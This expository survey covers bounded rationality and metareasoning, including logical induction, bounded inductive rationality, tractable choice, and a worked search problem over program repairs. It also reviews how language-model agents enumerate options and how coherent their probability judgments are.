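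The model can explain why early evidence has more influence than later evidence. An agent has to guess whether a hidden bit is 0 or 1. It gets a utility of 1 for a correct guess and loses 0.02 for each signal it reads. If signals are right 70% of the time, an agent that fixes the number of signals in advance should read five. Reading seven would raise its accuracy from 83.7% to 87.4%, but that gain of 0.037 in expected utility is less than the 0.04 it would lose by reading two more signals. The agent therefore ignores everything after the fifth signal.

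People who decide as they go how much evidence to hear can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose each witness counts for one point, and two jurors each stop listening once one side is three points ahead. One juror starts a point towards guilt and the other a point towards innocence. After two prosecution witnesses, the first juror reaches three points and decides on guilt. The second is only one point towards guilt, keeps listening, and decides on innocence after four defence witnesses.

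In the other model, computation doesn't reduce the agent's payoff, but the agent is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. In one of Halpern and colleagues' examples, a risky act yields 1 in good times and −1 in bad times, while a safe act always yields 0. Each round, times switch between good and bad with probability 0.001. The agent sees one of four signals, but only after taking the risky act. A simple automaton moves up one state after the most encouraging signal, down one after the most discouraging, and ignores the other two. In its lowest state it takes the safe act, but each round it has a small chance of trying the risky act again.

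Even an agent that always knew whether times were good or bad could average at most 0.5, because times are good half of the time. A five-state automaton averages more than 0.4. Halpern and colleagues prove that such automata approach the maximum as the number of states grows, provided changes between good and bad times become rare fast enough.

Like bounded optimality, both models select the best machine from a set without counting the computation needed to select it. They show that behaviour which looks irrational may be the best a limited machine can do, but not how a limited agent would find that machine.

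### Improving a plan without seeking the best one

The philosopher John Pollock, in *Thinking about Acting* (2006), rejected the search for an optimum. He argued that agents should evaluate plans, because an act is often worth doing only as part of a plan. But plans differ in how much they cover. Suppose buying bread at the supermarket is worth 4 and buying it at the bakery is worth 3. A plan to go to the bakery and post a letter next door may be worth 6, but adding another errand near the supermarket may make the supermarket trip better again. A fair comparison would need plans that cover everything the agent will ever do, and no real agent can search through those.

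Pollock proposed that an agent keep a single master plan, which combines all the plans it has adopted, and improve it through local changes. When the agent thinks of a plan for a particular goal, it adds that plan if doing so raises the expected utility of the master plan as a whole. It keeps looking for improvements, and when the time comes to act, it follows the best plan it has.

The agent therefore never has to prove that a plan is optimal, and it stops deliberating, at the latest, when it has to act. But an agent that makes only local improvements can get stuck, because two changes may be worthwhile together when neither is worthwhile alone, as with the programmer's two checks. Pollock's rule also doesn't specify how long the agent should look for improvements when it has no deadline.

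### Beliefs about unfinished computations

Pollock's agent and the agents in Halpern and colleagues' first model both need expected utilities. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) objects to theories that use probabilities to represent the results of unfinished computations, because estimates made with limited computation can't be expected to obey the laws of probability. An agent whose estimates obeyed those laws would be logically omniscient, so it would be certain that 181 divides 82,717 before doing the calculation.

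A traditional argument for the laws of probability is that a bookmaker can make a sure profit from anyone who breaks them. Every real agent fails this test, since a bookmaker who has done a calculation can always win money from an agent who hasn't. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI weakened the test in *Logical Induction* (2016). Each day, their agent sets a price between 0 and 1 for every mathematical statement, and a share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true. A separate process slowly proves theorems. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares at the agent's prices.

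Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings under every assignment of truth and falsehood that is consistent with what the process has proved so far. The trader exploits the agent if, over time, these values have a lower limit but no upper limit, so the trader risks a bounded amount and may gain an unbounded one. The agent meets the logical induction criterion if no trader that runs in polynomial time can exploit it.

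Suppose the agent keeps setting a price of 0.2 on claims that some distant decimal digit of π is 7, although only one in ten of these claims is true. A trader can sell a share in each claim, slowly enough for earlier bets to settle, and gain 0.1 per share on average. The trader's profit would grow without limit, so the agent's prices have to move towards 0.1, unless some fast method predicts the digits better than chance. Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that meets the logical induction criterion, so the standard is achievable in principle.

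The agent may still lose money to any trader for a while, because the criterion restricts its prices only in the long run and does not guarantee how good they are on a particular day. *ARCHES* notes that the theory also gives no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do, and no effective estimate of how much computation it needs for a given task.

### Promises that the agent has to test

Turning such prices into choices by maximizing expected utility is difficult because a bet on what an act would yield settles only if the agent takes that act. If an agent wrongly believes that an option is bad and never tries it, nothing corrects the belief. Random experiments would solve this, but in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) don't want rationality to require randomness.

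Their agent faces a series of decisions. In round t it chooses an option, states an estimate e_t of its reward, and receives a reward r_t between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, for example every rule that a computer can evaluate within a given time. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward h_t. The agent is rational in the relevant sense if it meets two conditions:

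- **No overestimation.** The average of e_t − r_t over the first T rounds must not stay above zero in the long run. For any positive ε, it eventually falls to ε or below and remains there.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must test it by taking the options it recommends. The sum of r_t − h_t over these tests must fall without limit across the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

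An agent can meet the first condition alone by always estimating 0. The second condition prevents this, because an agent with low estimates has to keep testing anything that promises more.

Suppose each round offers a choice between a sure reward of 0.4 and a reward equal to a binary digit of π that the agent can't compute in time. These digits average 0.5. One hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.9. In tests it falls short by 0.4 on average, so its cumulative shortfall grows without limit and the agent may reject it. Another recommends the digit and promises 0.49. It exceeds its promise by 0.01 on average, so the agent can't keep rejecting it and must eventually estimate a reward of at least 0.49. The same applies to promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. Since the agent's estimates can't exceed its average reward in the long run, its reward must average 0.5, which requires choosing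 the digit almost always. If the sure reward were 0.6, the agent would take it by the same reasoning.

The theory also covers choices whose results depend on the agent's own reasoning. Suppose option A gives a reward of 0.5, and option B gives 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know its choice in advance and would then prefer the other option, which is a contradiction. An agent that meets Oesterheld and colleagues' conditions learns to take A, because the hypothesis that A gives 0.5 is always correct.

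Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by running an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the wealth it has accumulated. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much therefore run out of wealth. A small allowance lets them bid again from time to time, so the agent never permanently stops testing them. Such an agent needs slightly more computation than the hypotheses it covers. If one of those hypotheses could predict the agent's choice, it could always recommend something else and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it.

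The guarantees hold only in the limit, so an agent could choose at random for the first billion rounds and still meet both conditions. How soon it learns depends on details the theory leaves open. In one version of the auction, the hypothesis in position i on the list receives an allowance of 1/(n · i²) in round n. If the hypothesis that promises 0.49 were tenth on the list, and a hypothesis that takes the sure 0.4 won every auction until then, the tenth would need about 10^17 rounds to save enough allowance for its first winning bid. With an allowance of 1/(√n · i²), it would need about 430 rounds, but the agent might overestimate its rewards by more in the early rounds.

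Oesterheld and colleagues contrast their standard with bounded optimality. They can construct a general agent that meets their standard, whereas a bounded-optimal program is usually hard to find. However, a bounded-optimal program is the best one available from the start. Their agent also considers only the current round's reward. Requiring it to test every promising hypothesis would be dangerous if a single bad choice could do lasting damage.

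### Tractable choices that break the axioms

The logical induction criterion keeps something like the laws of probability as a long-run ideal. *Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) shows that an agent can sometimes do better by giving up the axioms of expected utility. The agent in the paper makes n decisions at once, like an investor choosing among many assets, and cares about the combined result. Its choices are tractable if an algorithm can produce them in time polynomial in the length of the problem's description.

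Suppose first that the agent treats the n results as interchangeable. Camara proves that, if P ≠ NP, it can tractably maximize expected utility only if its utility function has the form

u(x) = f(x_1) + … + f(x_n).

An agent with limited computation can make each decision without considering the others, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. For this to be optimal, an investor who cares about total income would have to be neutral towards risk. A cautious investor has more reason to buy shares in an ice-cream maker if they already own shares in an umbrella maker, so they need to assess the two purchases together. But assessing 30 purchases together, with two options for each, means considering about a billion combinations.

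If the results aren't interchangeable, the utility function may include some interactions, as long as there are few enough of them. In Camara's example, a person chooses where to live and which sunscreen and winter coat to buy. They can plan the purchases for each location and then pick the location. With 10 locations and 20 goods in five versions each, this takes about 1,000 evaluations, while checking every combination would take about 10^15.

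Many plausible aims depend too much on how choices interact for an agent to optimize each choice separately. Suppose a firm has 20 laboratories and needs at least one to succeed. Each laboratory can follow a popular approach, which has a 10% chance of working and works either for every laboratory that uses it or for none. Or it can follow its own approach, which has an independent 5% chance of working. If each laboratory maximizes its own chance, all 20 follow the popular approach and the firm has a 10% chance of success. The firm could instead use a greedy rule, assigning approaches one laboratory at a time and picking whichever adds most to the firm's chance given the choices already made. One laboratory then follows the popular approach, the other 19 follow their own, and the firm has a 66% chance of success.

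For an aim of this kind, the greedy rule always achieves at least half the best possible expected result. Camara proves that, for many objectives and under an assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, no tractable rule that maximizes the expected value of any utility function can guarantee even a small fixed share of the optimum. Some tractable rules guarantee at least half, but they violate the axioms. An observer who tested the choices of an agent following such a rule for consistency would call the agent irrational, although it served its aims better than a consistent agent could.

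Like Liu's theorem, these results concern the worst case. In *Tractable Choice*, Camara considers an algorithm that solves 99% of problems in a minute and needs a year for the rest. A sensible agent would run it for a minute and settle for a worse choice if it hadn't finished. This policy is tractable, because it always produces a choice in time, but it isn't rational by the usual definition, which requires the best choice in every case. Camara concludes that people who object to worst-case analysis should change the definition of rationality and keep the definition of tractability.

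## The methods compared on one worked problem

Suppose a programmer has 100 candidate repairs for a slow program, in ten families of ten. One family might be changes to the database queries and another might be ways to store results for reuse. In two of the families each repair is worth between 0.5 and 1, and in the other eight each is worth between 0 and 0.5, with all values in each range equally likely. The programmer knows this, but not which two families are promising. Testing a repair reveals its value, and checking a family reveals whether it is promising. The programmer will apply one repair, tested or not, and the final score is that repair's value minus 0.02 for each test or check.

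### What each method earns

A repair picked at random is worth 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.35 on average. Testing all 100 repairs finds the best one, which is worth 0.976 on average, but the tests subtract 2.00. The net value is −1.02, so the programmer would do better to leave the program alone. If the number of tests is fixed, eight or nine is best, with a net value of 0.59.

A satisficer who ignores the families needs a reservation value z, the level at which one more test gains exactly what it costs. A test beats z only if the repair comes from a promising family (probability 0.2) and is worth more than z (probability 2(1 − z)), and it then gains (1 − z)/2 on average. So

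0.2 × 2(1 − z) × (1 − z)/2 = 0.2(1 − z)² = 0.02, which gives z = 0.684.

The search also nets 0.684 if each test is an independent draw. But exactly 20 repairs are good, so each poor result slightly improves the odds for the rest, and the true figure is about 0.69. The values of the 80 poor repairs don't affect the level, because a reservation value depends only on the upper end of the distribution (Weitzman, 1979, *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*). If the poor repairs were all worth nothing, the satisficer would net the same, while a random choice would fall from 0.35 to 0.15.

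The programmer can also check families until a promising one turns up, then choose any member of it. On average, 2.67 poor families come up before the first promising one, so the search takes 3.67 checks. Any member of the promising family is worth 0.75, and subtracting 0.073 for the checks leaves a net value of 0.677.

Satisficing within the promising family does better. The equation becomes (1 − z)² = 0.02, so z = 0.859. That would be the net value within the family if the supply of repairs were unlimited, but there are only ten. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) describes an exact result for a finite pool. The net value of the search equals the expected highest value among the options after each value is capped at that option's reservation value. All ten repairs are worth less than y with probability (2y − 1)^10. Integrating this from 0.5 to 0.859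 gives 0.001, which lowers the net value within the family from 0.859 to 0.857. Subtracting the checks leaves 0.784.

| Method | Tests | Checks | Average value of the repair | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick at random | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Test everything | 100 | 0 | 0.98 | −1.02 |
| Test 8, take the best | 8 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Satisfice at 0.684, ignoring families | 7.9 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
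| Find a promising family, take any member | 0 | 3.7 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Find a promising family, test 4, take the best | 4 | 3.7 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Find a promising family, satisfice at 0.859 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Test one repair per family until one exceeds 0.5, then satisfice in that family | 6.1 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

The last method does best because each test also shows whether a family is promising. A result above 0.5 can only come from a promising family, and one below 0.5 rules the family out. The programmer wastes 8/3 tests on poor families on average, which reduces the net value of 0.857 from the promising family by 0.053, to 0.804. Even an unlimited supply of repairs in that family would add only about 0.001.

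Weitzman's rule assumes independent values, so it doesn't cover this method. Weitzman thought it plausible that an option whose value is highly correlated with others should be opened earlier, other things being equal, but he saw no simple rule for how much earlier. *Approximating Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2021) describes the difficulty as a balance between finding a good option quickly and learning about the unopened options. These aims hardly conflict in the repair problem, because the ranges don't overlap. If promising families also contained some poor repairs, one low result wouldn't rule a family out, and a reliable check could be worth running again.

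### When combining methods pays

For a programmer who doesn't use tests to identify families, the check is worthwhile as long as its penalty k satisfies 0.857 − 3.67k > 0.684, so k can be at most about 0.047. Compared with the one-test-per-family method, the limit is only about 0.015. Whether a check with k = 0.02 is worthwhile therefore depends on whether the programmer has thought of the one-test-per-family method.

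The best method depends on how much each test subtracts from the value of the result. If a test subtracts less than about 0.005 and a check still subtracts 0.02, the programmer should ignore the families and test more repairs. If a test subtracts more than 0.0625, she should find a promising family and apply any member untested, because an untested member is worth 0.75 and one test can improve on that by only 0.25² = 0.0625 on average. Between these limits, checking and then satisficing beats either step alone.

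Doval (2018), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, studies searches in which an agent may take an option without testing it. Each option then has a second cutoff, below its reservation value, which she calls the backup value. Suppose one untested repair is left in the promising family. It is worth testing only if the value of the best alternative is between 0.641 and 0.859. Below 0.641, the programmer should apply the repair without testing it, because a test is too unlikely to give a result bad enough to change her mind.

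Doval also shows that this freedom can change the best order of search. In her example, a student can visit two schools, and each visit reduces the student's payoff by 0.25. School A is worth 1, 2 or 5, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and school B is worth 0 or 3 with equal probability. Their reservation values are 4 and 2.5, so Weitzman's rule starts with A. Starting with B is better because the student can accept A without a visit if B is worth 0. The expected payoff is 2.625 when starting with B and 2.5625 when starting with A. Fu, Li and Liu (2022), in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, prove that finding the best policy for such searches is NP-hard in general, though a polynomial-time method can find a policy whose expected payoff is within any chosen percentage of the best.

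Families also help less when good ones are common. If five of the ten were promising, satisficing without families would net 0.80 and checking first would net 0.82, a gain of 0.02 instead of 0.10. *Thompson Sampling for Bandits with Clustered Arms* (Carlsson, Dubhashi and Johansson, 2021) reports a similar pattern in bandit problems. Its algorithm picks a group and then an option within it. At both steps, it draws a plausible value for every candidate from its current beliefs and takes the highest. Its advantage over the same method without groups vanished as the best group came to contain a large share of the options.

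Their guarantee assumes that every option in the best group beats every option elsewhere. It improves as the best group gets narrower and lies further from the others. They also tested 100 options in ten groups that broke this assumption, and the grouped method still had less regret. Gore and Chaporkar (2025) study groups whose members differ by at most a known amount. In *Clus-UCB*, they derive a lower limit on long-run regret that improves on the classical limit for ungrouped options, and they give an algorithm that comes close to the new limit.

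If the repairs are shuffled among the families, two families still pass the check, but passing is no longer related to value. A programmer who runs the checks, ignores the results and satisfices over the whole pool nets 0.61 instead of 0.68, because the checks use up 0.07 and give her no useful information. One who trusts the results nets about 0.56, because she keeps searching for a repair worth at least 0.859 in a family that is no better than average.

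### A side effect that no test measures

The tests measure speed. Suppose that one of the 100 repairs also destroys customer data, a loss of 100, and that the programmer has never thought of this. If the side effect has nothing to do with speed, every method picks that repair with probability 0.01 and loses 1.00 on average. The ranking in the table stays the same, but the best method now nets −0.20, so doing nothing would be better than any of them. Testing all 100 repairs gives no more protection than testing none. (A test that could detect the damage might still miss it, as samples miss rare outcomes, if the damage seldom occurred.)

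The side effect may also be the reason the repair is fast, for instance because the program no longer saves its data. Let this repair belong to a promising family and have a measured value of 1. The probability of choosing it then depends on how hard the method selects for speed:

| Method | Probability of choosing the destructive repair |
|---|---|
| Pick at random | 1% |
| Find a promising family, take any member | 5% |
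| Test 8, take the best | 8% |
| Satisfice at 0.684, ignoring families | 8% |
| Find a promising family, satisfice at 0.859 | 17% |
| Test one repair per family, then satisfice | 17% |
| Test everything | 100% |

The two methods with the highest net values are 17 times as likely to cause the disaster as a random choice. More tests make things worse here, as in best-of-n selection with a flawed score.

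### Choosing among the methods

An agent that calculates the value of each computation doesn't need to be told which method to use. At the start, its best option without computing is to apply a random repair, worth 0.35. Suppose it had to act right after one more step.

- **A check** finds a promising family with probability 0.2, and a member is then worth 0.75. Otherwise the agent picks from the other nine families, where a repair averages 0.361. The average is 0.439, so the check is worth 0.439 − 0.35 − 0.02 = 0.069.
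- **A test** gives a result above 0.5 with probability 0.2. The agent can keep that repair or take another member of its family untested, and the better of the two averages 0.8125. After a low result, the better of the tested repair and an untested one from elsewhere averages 0.380. The overall average is 0.467, so the test is worth 0.097.

The agent therefore tests a repair. If the result is low, it repeats the calculation with the remaining nine families and tests a repair from one of them. If the result is above 0.5, another test in the same family has an expected gain of (1 − y)², where y is the larger of 0.75 and the best result so far. The agent continues testing in that family until it has a repair worth at least 0.859. This is the last method in the first table, and the agent reaches it by looking only one step ahead, which isn't always enough.

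Every number in this calculation comes from the description of the problem: two promising families in ten, the two ranges, and what a test reveals. A programmer who had only the list of repairs could not do the calculation. Hay and colleagues build this requirement into their definition of the metareasoning problem, which starts from a joint probability distribution over the values of the acts and the results of all available computations.

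An agent that relies on wrong distributions can do worse than one that uses none. If no family is promising, the satisficer that accepts nothing below 0.684 tests all 100 repairs and nets −1.50. The metareasoning agent gets eight low results and becomes certain that the last two families are the promising ones. It then gets a ninth low result, which has probability zero under its model, so it can't use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs.

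An agent could estimate the distributions from past cases. For independent options, Beyhaghi and Cai report that the number of samples needed to come within ε of the best policy grows roughly as the number of options divided by ε². With 100 options and ε = 0.05, this is 40,000 samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. At 0.02 per test, one repair could never justify that many, although the programmer would need far fewer if she already knew which repairs were alike. The agent could also learn the distributions while searching. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, shows that reservation values remain optimal under a large class of learning rules.

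Even with the right distributions, the calculation is usually much harder than it was here. In this problem the repairs in a family are interchangeable, so the agent only has to track which families it has ruled out and the best result so far. Conitzer and Sandholm prove in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that dividing deliberation among several possible acts is NP-hard even if evaluating each act is extremely simple. Lin (2015) shows in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* that metareasoning about a Markov decision process is at most polynomially harder than solving the process when thinking time isn't counted, but still finds optimal metareasoning impractical in general and uses approximations.

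*Markovian Pandora's box* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies an easier case, in which examining one option opens the way to others whose values depend on it. If these dependencies form separate trees and the distributions are known, an algorithm can find the best policy in polynomial time. The repair problem would fit this case if the agent had to test a repair before applying it and each family were independently promising with probability 0.2. A family would then have a reservation value of about 0.757, so checking it would be worthwhile as long as the best repair found so far had a lower value. With more complex dependencies, even guaranteeing 99.97% of the best result is NP-hard.

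An agent can use less computation by learning which method works without learning why. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* summarises a model by Lieder and Griffiths that treats choosing a strategy as a learnable skill, and reports that the model captured how people's choices changed with experience and carried over to new problems. An agent with many similar programs to repair could record the net value it gets from each method. Satisficing without families and testing one repair per family differ by about 0.11 in net value, and individual results vary little enough that a dozen tries of each would usually show which is better. The record would be a poor guide to programs whose repairs fall into families of a different kind.

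The guarantees in the table below all concern measured value, so none of them covers the destructive repair.

| Method | What the agent must know | What it saves | What it can guarantee | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate everything | Every option | Nothing | The highest measured value | The evaluations cost more than the choice is worth |
| Merge options into families | Which options belong together, and which family is best | Evaluating the members one by one | A choice no further from the best than the spread within the best family | The families say little about value, or hide differences that matter |
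| Sample n options and take the best | How to draw options; the distribution, to set n well | All but n evaluations | A high rank with a known probability (8 tests include one of the top 20 repairs 84% of the time) | It misses rare options and keeps testing after an early success |
| Satisfice | A level that options can reach; the distribution and the cost, to set it well | Every evaluation after the first acceptable option | A value at or above the level, if the search stops by meeting it | A high level prolongs the search; a low one ends it too soon |
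| Find a family, then satisfice | The families, and the distribution within the good ones | Tests of poor families, and of good repairs after the first acceptable one | As for satisficing, with a higher level | Misleading families make the agent hold out in the wrong place |
| Metareasoning | The joint distribution of values and of the results of computations | Computations that are not worth their cost | The best average net value, if the distributions are right and the agent can solve the planning problem | Wrong distributions mislead it, and its own calculations may cost more than they save |

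## How language-model agents represent options and outcomes

The metareasoning agent in the repair problem started with a list of 100 repairs and the possible results of each test. A language-model agent usually has to write its own list, a few options at a time, and it describes both the options and their consequences in words. It therefore considers only a sample of its possible actions, and each description merges many possible courses of events.

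### One step of an agent

A language-model agent might handle customer support for a phone company. When a customer writes that she can't send picture messages, software gives the model a prompt with the company's rules, a troubleshooting guide, the available tools and the conversation so far. The model might write that the phone could be in airplane mode or that roaming could be off. It might add that if the phone is in airplane mode, switching that off would solve the problem, and that airplane mode is the quickest thing to check. It then writes a message asking her to look for the airplane icon, and the software adds her answer to the next prompt.

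*UProp* (2025) gives the usual formal description of such a step. The decision y_t is a random draw from

p(y_t | x, y_1, o_1, …, y_(t−1), o_(t−1)),

where x is the instruction, the other y's are earlier decisions and the o's are observations. This is the agent's default distribution, which depends on the model's training and the prompt. The formula contains no list of options. Unless something makes the model write alternatives, the agent may draw one act and carry it out.

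The wording of a proposal also determines which cases it groups together. "Ask her to check the settings" covers questions about airplane mode, roaming and network type, and "The problem is solved" covers both a lasting repair and one that fails on her next trip abroad. The model can compare two such descriptions without separating the cases they cover.

### Searching over written steps

*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) surveys several designs that make the proposed options explicit. In Tree of Thoughts, from 2023, one language model writes possible next steps from a partial solution and another rates how promising each one is. An ordinary search algorithm then chooses which partial solution to extend. The Modular Agentic Planner, from 2025, has separate modules for proposing an action, predicting the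 resulting state, evaluating that state, breaking up the task and checking for errors. Liu, Arumugam and colleagues suggest that ordinary step-by-step reasoning is also a greedy search that extends a single line of thought, based on an evaluation that the model never writes out.

If a language model proposes three options at each of four steps, the complete tree has 81 leaves. Searching all of them won't find the best first step if it wasn't among the three options the model proposed.

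An agent can also misjudge an act by considering only one of its possible outcomes. According to *PlanU* (2025), a planner called RAP queries a language model several times for the outcome of an act and continues from the most frequent answer. Suppose an act gains 10 with probability 0.6 and loses 20 with probability 0.4. Its expected value is −2, but a planner that keeps only the most frequent outcome assigns it a value of 10. Averaging over the sampled outcomes, as the sparse sampling algorithm does, would avoid this mistake.

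### DeLLMa

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DeLLMa*, had a model help to fill in a decision table. Their system receives a goal, a list of acts and some background text. In one test, a farmer wants to know which fruit will bring in the most revenue. DeLLMa then works as follows:

1. The model names factors that could affect the result and a few possible values for each.
2. It rates every value on a six-point scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely", and a program converts the ratings into probabilities.
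3. The program samples states by drawing a value for each factor, and pairs each sampled state with every act.
4. The model ranks these pairs in small batches, and a statistical method turns the rankings into utilities.
5. The program averages each act's utilities over the sampled states and picks the act with the highest average.

Ten factors with four values each define about a million states, so sampling saves a lot of computation. Since all acts face the same sampled states, a lucky draw can't favour one of them. But the program draws the factors independently, so it can't represent a drought that both reduces the harvest and raises prices. The utilities are also doubtful because they come from rankings, and how reliably one result beats others is a poor guide to how much more money it brings.

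At its best, DeLLMa chose the right fruit in 73.3% of 120 problems and the right stock in 64.2%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 33.3% and 35.0% when asked directly. The fruit problems are less informative than their number suggests, because they are all the possible choices among two or more of the same seven fruits, with data for one year. Guessing at random would get 30% of them right. The year's best fruit appears in 63 of the 120, so a system that knew only which fruit was best would get more than half right.

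Liu, Fu and colleagues also replaced the model's probabilities with equal ones. In this smaller test, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 60.0% to 58.3%, while Claude 3's fell from 40.8% to 32.5%. For GPT-4, comparing acts in concrete imagined situations seems to have produced most of the gain, even without estimates of how likely each situation was.

### Designs since DeLLMa

DeLLMa doesn't generate acts, and *PlanU* notes that DeLLMa doesn't learn from their results. Some later agents do. Liu, Arumugam and colleagues describe a 2025 design in which the agent keeps a written summary of what it knows and doesn't know about its surroundings. The agent uses the summary to write one plausible description of them, acts as though that description were true, and then revises the summary. Reasoning models can often break up tasks on their own, so explicit schemes for doing this have become less necessary.

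Some recent models, called decision models, take a question with a fixed set of answers and return a probability for each one instead of text. The company TypeSafe released one called Jev in September 2026. Other software can act on the probabilities directly, but a person or another program still has to write the options.

Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Bellman Language Models*, use a program instead of a language model to make recurring decisions. Simple text-matching rules extract from each support conversation only the facts that the next move depends on, such as the kind of problem and which checks remain. Past conversations show how often each check finds a fault and how many customer turns it takes. The program solves the resulting Markov decision process once and then makes the moves, calling the language model only when the solution doesn't determine what to send.

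In a small example with eight past cases, roaming is off in six, while airplane mode and a wrong network setting each appear in four. Checking roaming or airplane mode takes one customer turn and checking the network setting takes two, so the chances of finding a fault per turn are 0.75 for roaming, 0.5 for airplane mode and 0.25 for the network setting. Making the checks in that order takes 21 turns over the eight cases, and the other orders take 22 to 30.

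On simulated phone-support cases, the open model Qwen3.8-27B solved 29% of tasks by itself and 96% with this method. The program solved 79% without a language model. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 96% without the method and only two more tasks with it. Language models played the customers, who may vary less than real ones. The method helped little with repairing the mathematics library SymPy, a task in which most of the work is writing code and few decisions repeat.

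Vatsa and Eiers also ran a simulated coding task in which they knew the true probabilities. A solver that used a language model's estimates made decisions as good as one that used the true probabilities, but the model did worse when it made the decisions itself.

### Whether the parts add up to the whole

Expected utility is partition invariant only if the probability of a category equals the sum of the probabilities of its parts. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested this on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA 2, with 24 pairs of events from weather and politics. "A or B" consists of A together with "B but not A", so coherent answers satisfy

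P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0.

The models broke this and similar rules in much the same way people do, with the parts adding up to more than the whole. Larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths suggest an explanation from research on human judgment, the Bayesian Sampler. In this theory, a person imagines N cases and combines them with a prior belief that pulls every estimate towards one half. If θ is the underlying probability and β the strength of the prior, the average estimate is

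N/(N + 2β) · θ + β/(N + 2β).

With N = 10 and β = 1, parts with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2 get estimates of 0.33 and 0.25, which add up to 0.58, while the estimate for the whole stays at 0.5. Each further split adds another 1/12 to the total. An agent that listed ten ways for a plan to fail and added up its estimates would overstate the chance of failure by 0.75.

That last figure is an inference from a theory about people. Zhu and Griffiths measured only a similar pattern of errors, and they acknowledge that a rival theory, in which noise distorts the estimates, also fits the pattern.

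Newer tests fit the human analogy only in part. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) used 160 items to which exactly one of three labels applied, and asked Jev about each label separately. Jev's three probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. With its pull toward 0.5 set to match this sum, the Bayesian Sampler predicts an average of 0.62 for both "is it either X or Y?" and "is it not Z?", which describe the same event. Jev averaged 0.62 on the first question but 0.67 on the second.

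Qwen3.8-27B's three probabilities added up to 0.71, which a pull towards one half could not produce. For 196 of 480 statements, the model favoured "no" for both the statement and its negation. These figures come from the probability of "yes" as the model's first word, with its reasoning switched off. When the model wrote out its probabilities instead, the sum for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.12 on average, compared with 0.29 before. Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5 handled such pairs almost perfectly.

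### Tests on larger models

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It divided the next day's return on a stock into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that the ranges can form, each in a separate session. In one case, a model assigned probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined. Someone who bought a bet on each range and sold a bet on the combined range at those prices, with a third of the stake on each bet, would gain about 0.011 per unit staked whatever the return was.

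The largest sure profit of this kind also equals the smallest adjustment that would make the answers coherent, measured by the largest change to any one probability. Over 100 cases, it averaged 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, an error that will rarely affect a choice. For Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent, the average was 0.199, which could often affect one.

Most of the other experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, and asking it about all 14 events in one query removed nearly all of its incoherence. Irrelevant remarks increased the incoherence, in some cases about tenfold, and even "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" had a significant effect. Andrews and Sarkar tested forecasts, not agents, but a language-model agent's prompt fills up with similarly irrelevant material as the agent works.

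Models that follow one rule of probability can still break others. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested whether models rate "A and B" as more likely than A, a well-known human error. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never did so in English. But when a probability should have moved steadily in one direction as a cause got stronger, their estimates reversed direction in 29% to 33% of cases. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, under one measure of model confidence, 31% of checks broke the rule that a claim must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. In a related failure, rewording a claim changed the model's confidence, and this became more frequent with more samples per question.

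### When merging changes the choice

Incoherent probabilities can also change which answer a model picks. In *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, Noh, Hong and Kang (2026) asked decision models multiple-choice questions about images, then merged some of the options. Asked where the guitar was in an image of a guitar and a dog, one model gave the correct answer, "upper left", a probability of 0.98. After the researchers merged "upper left" and "bottom right" into one option, the model gave that option 0.31 and picked "center".

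Across 3,427 merged options of the form "A or B", this model's probability for the merged option was on average 11.5 percentage points lower than the sum of the probabilities for its parts. In 31% of cases, it was at least 5 points lower than the probability for the likelier part alone. The largest model, with 26 billion parameters, had a smaller shortfall of 5.4 points. Across the models, the strength of a merged option was closer to an average of its members' strengths than to their sum.

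Such an error could change the decision of the trader at the football ground. With "somebody wins" at its correct probability of 0.5, home souvenirs led the other act by 0.3. If 11.5 percentage points of probability shifted from this merged category to the draw, the two acts would be almost equal, and any larger error would reverse their ranking.

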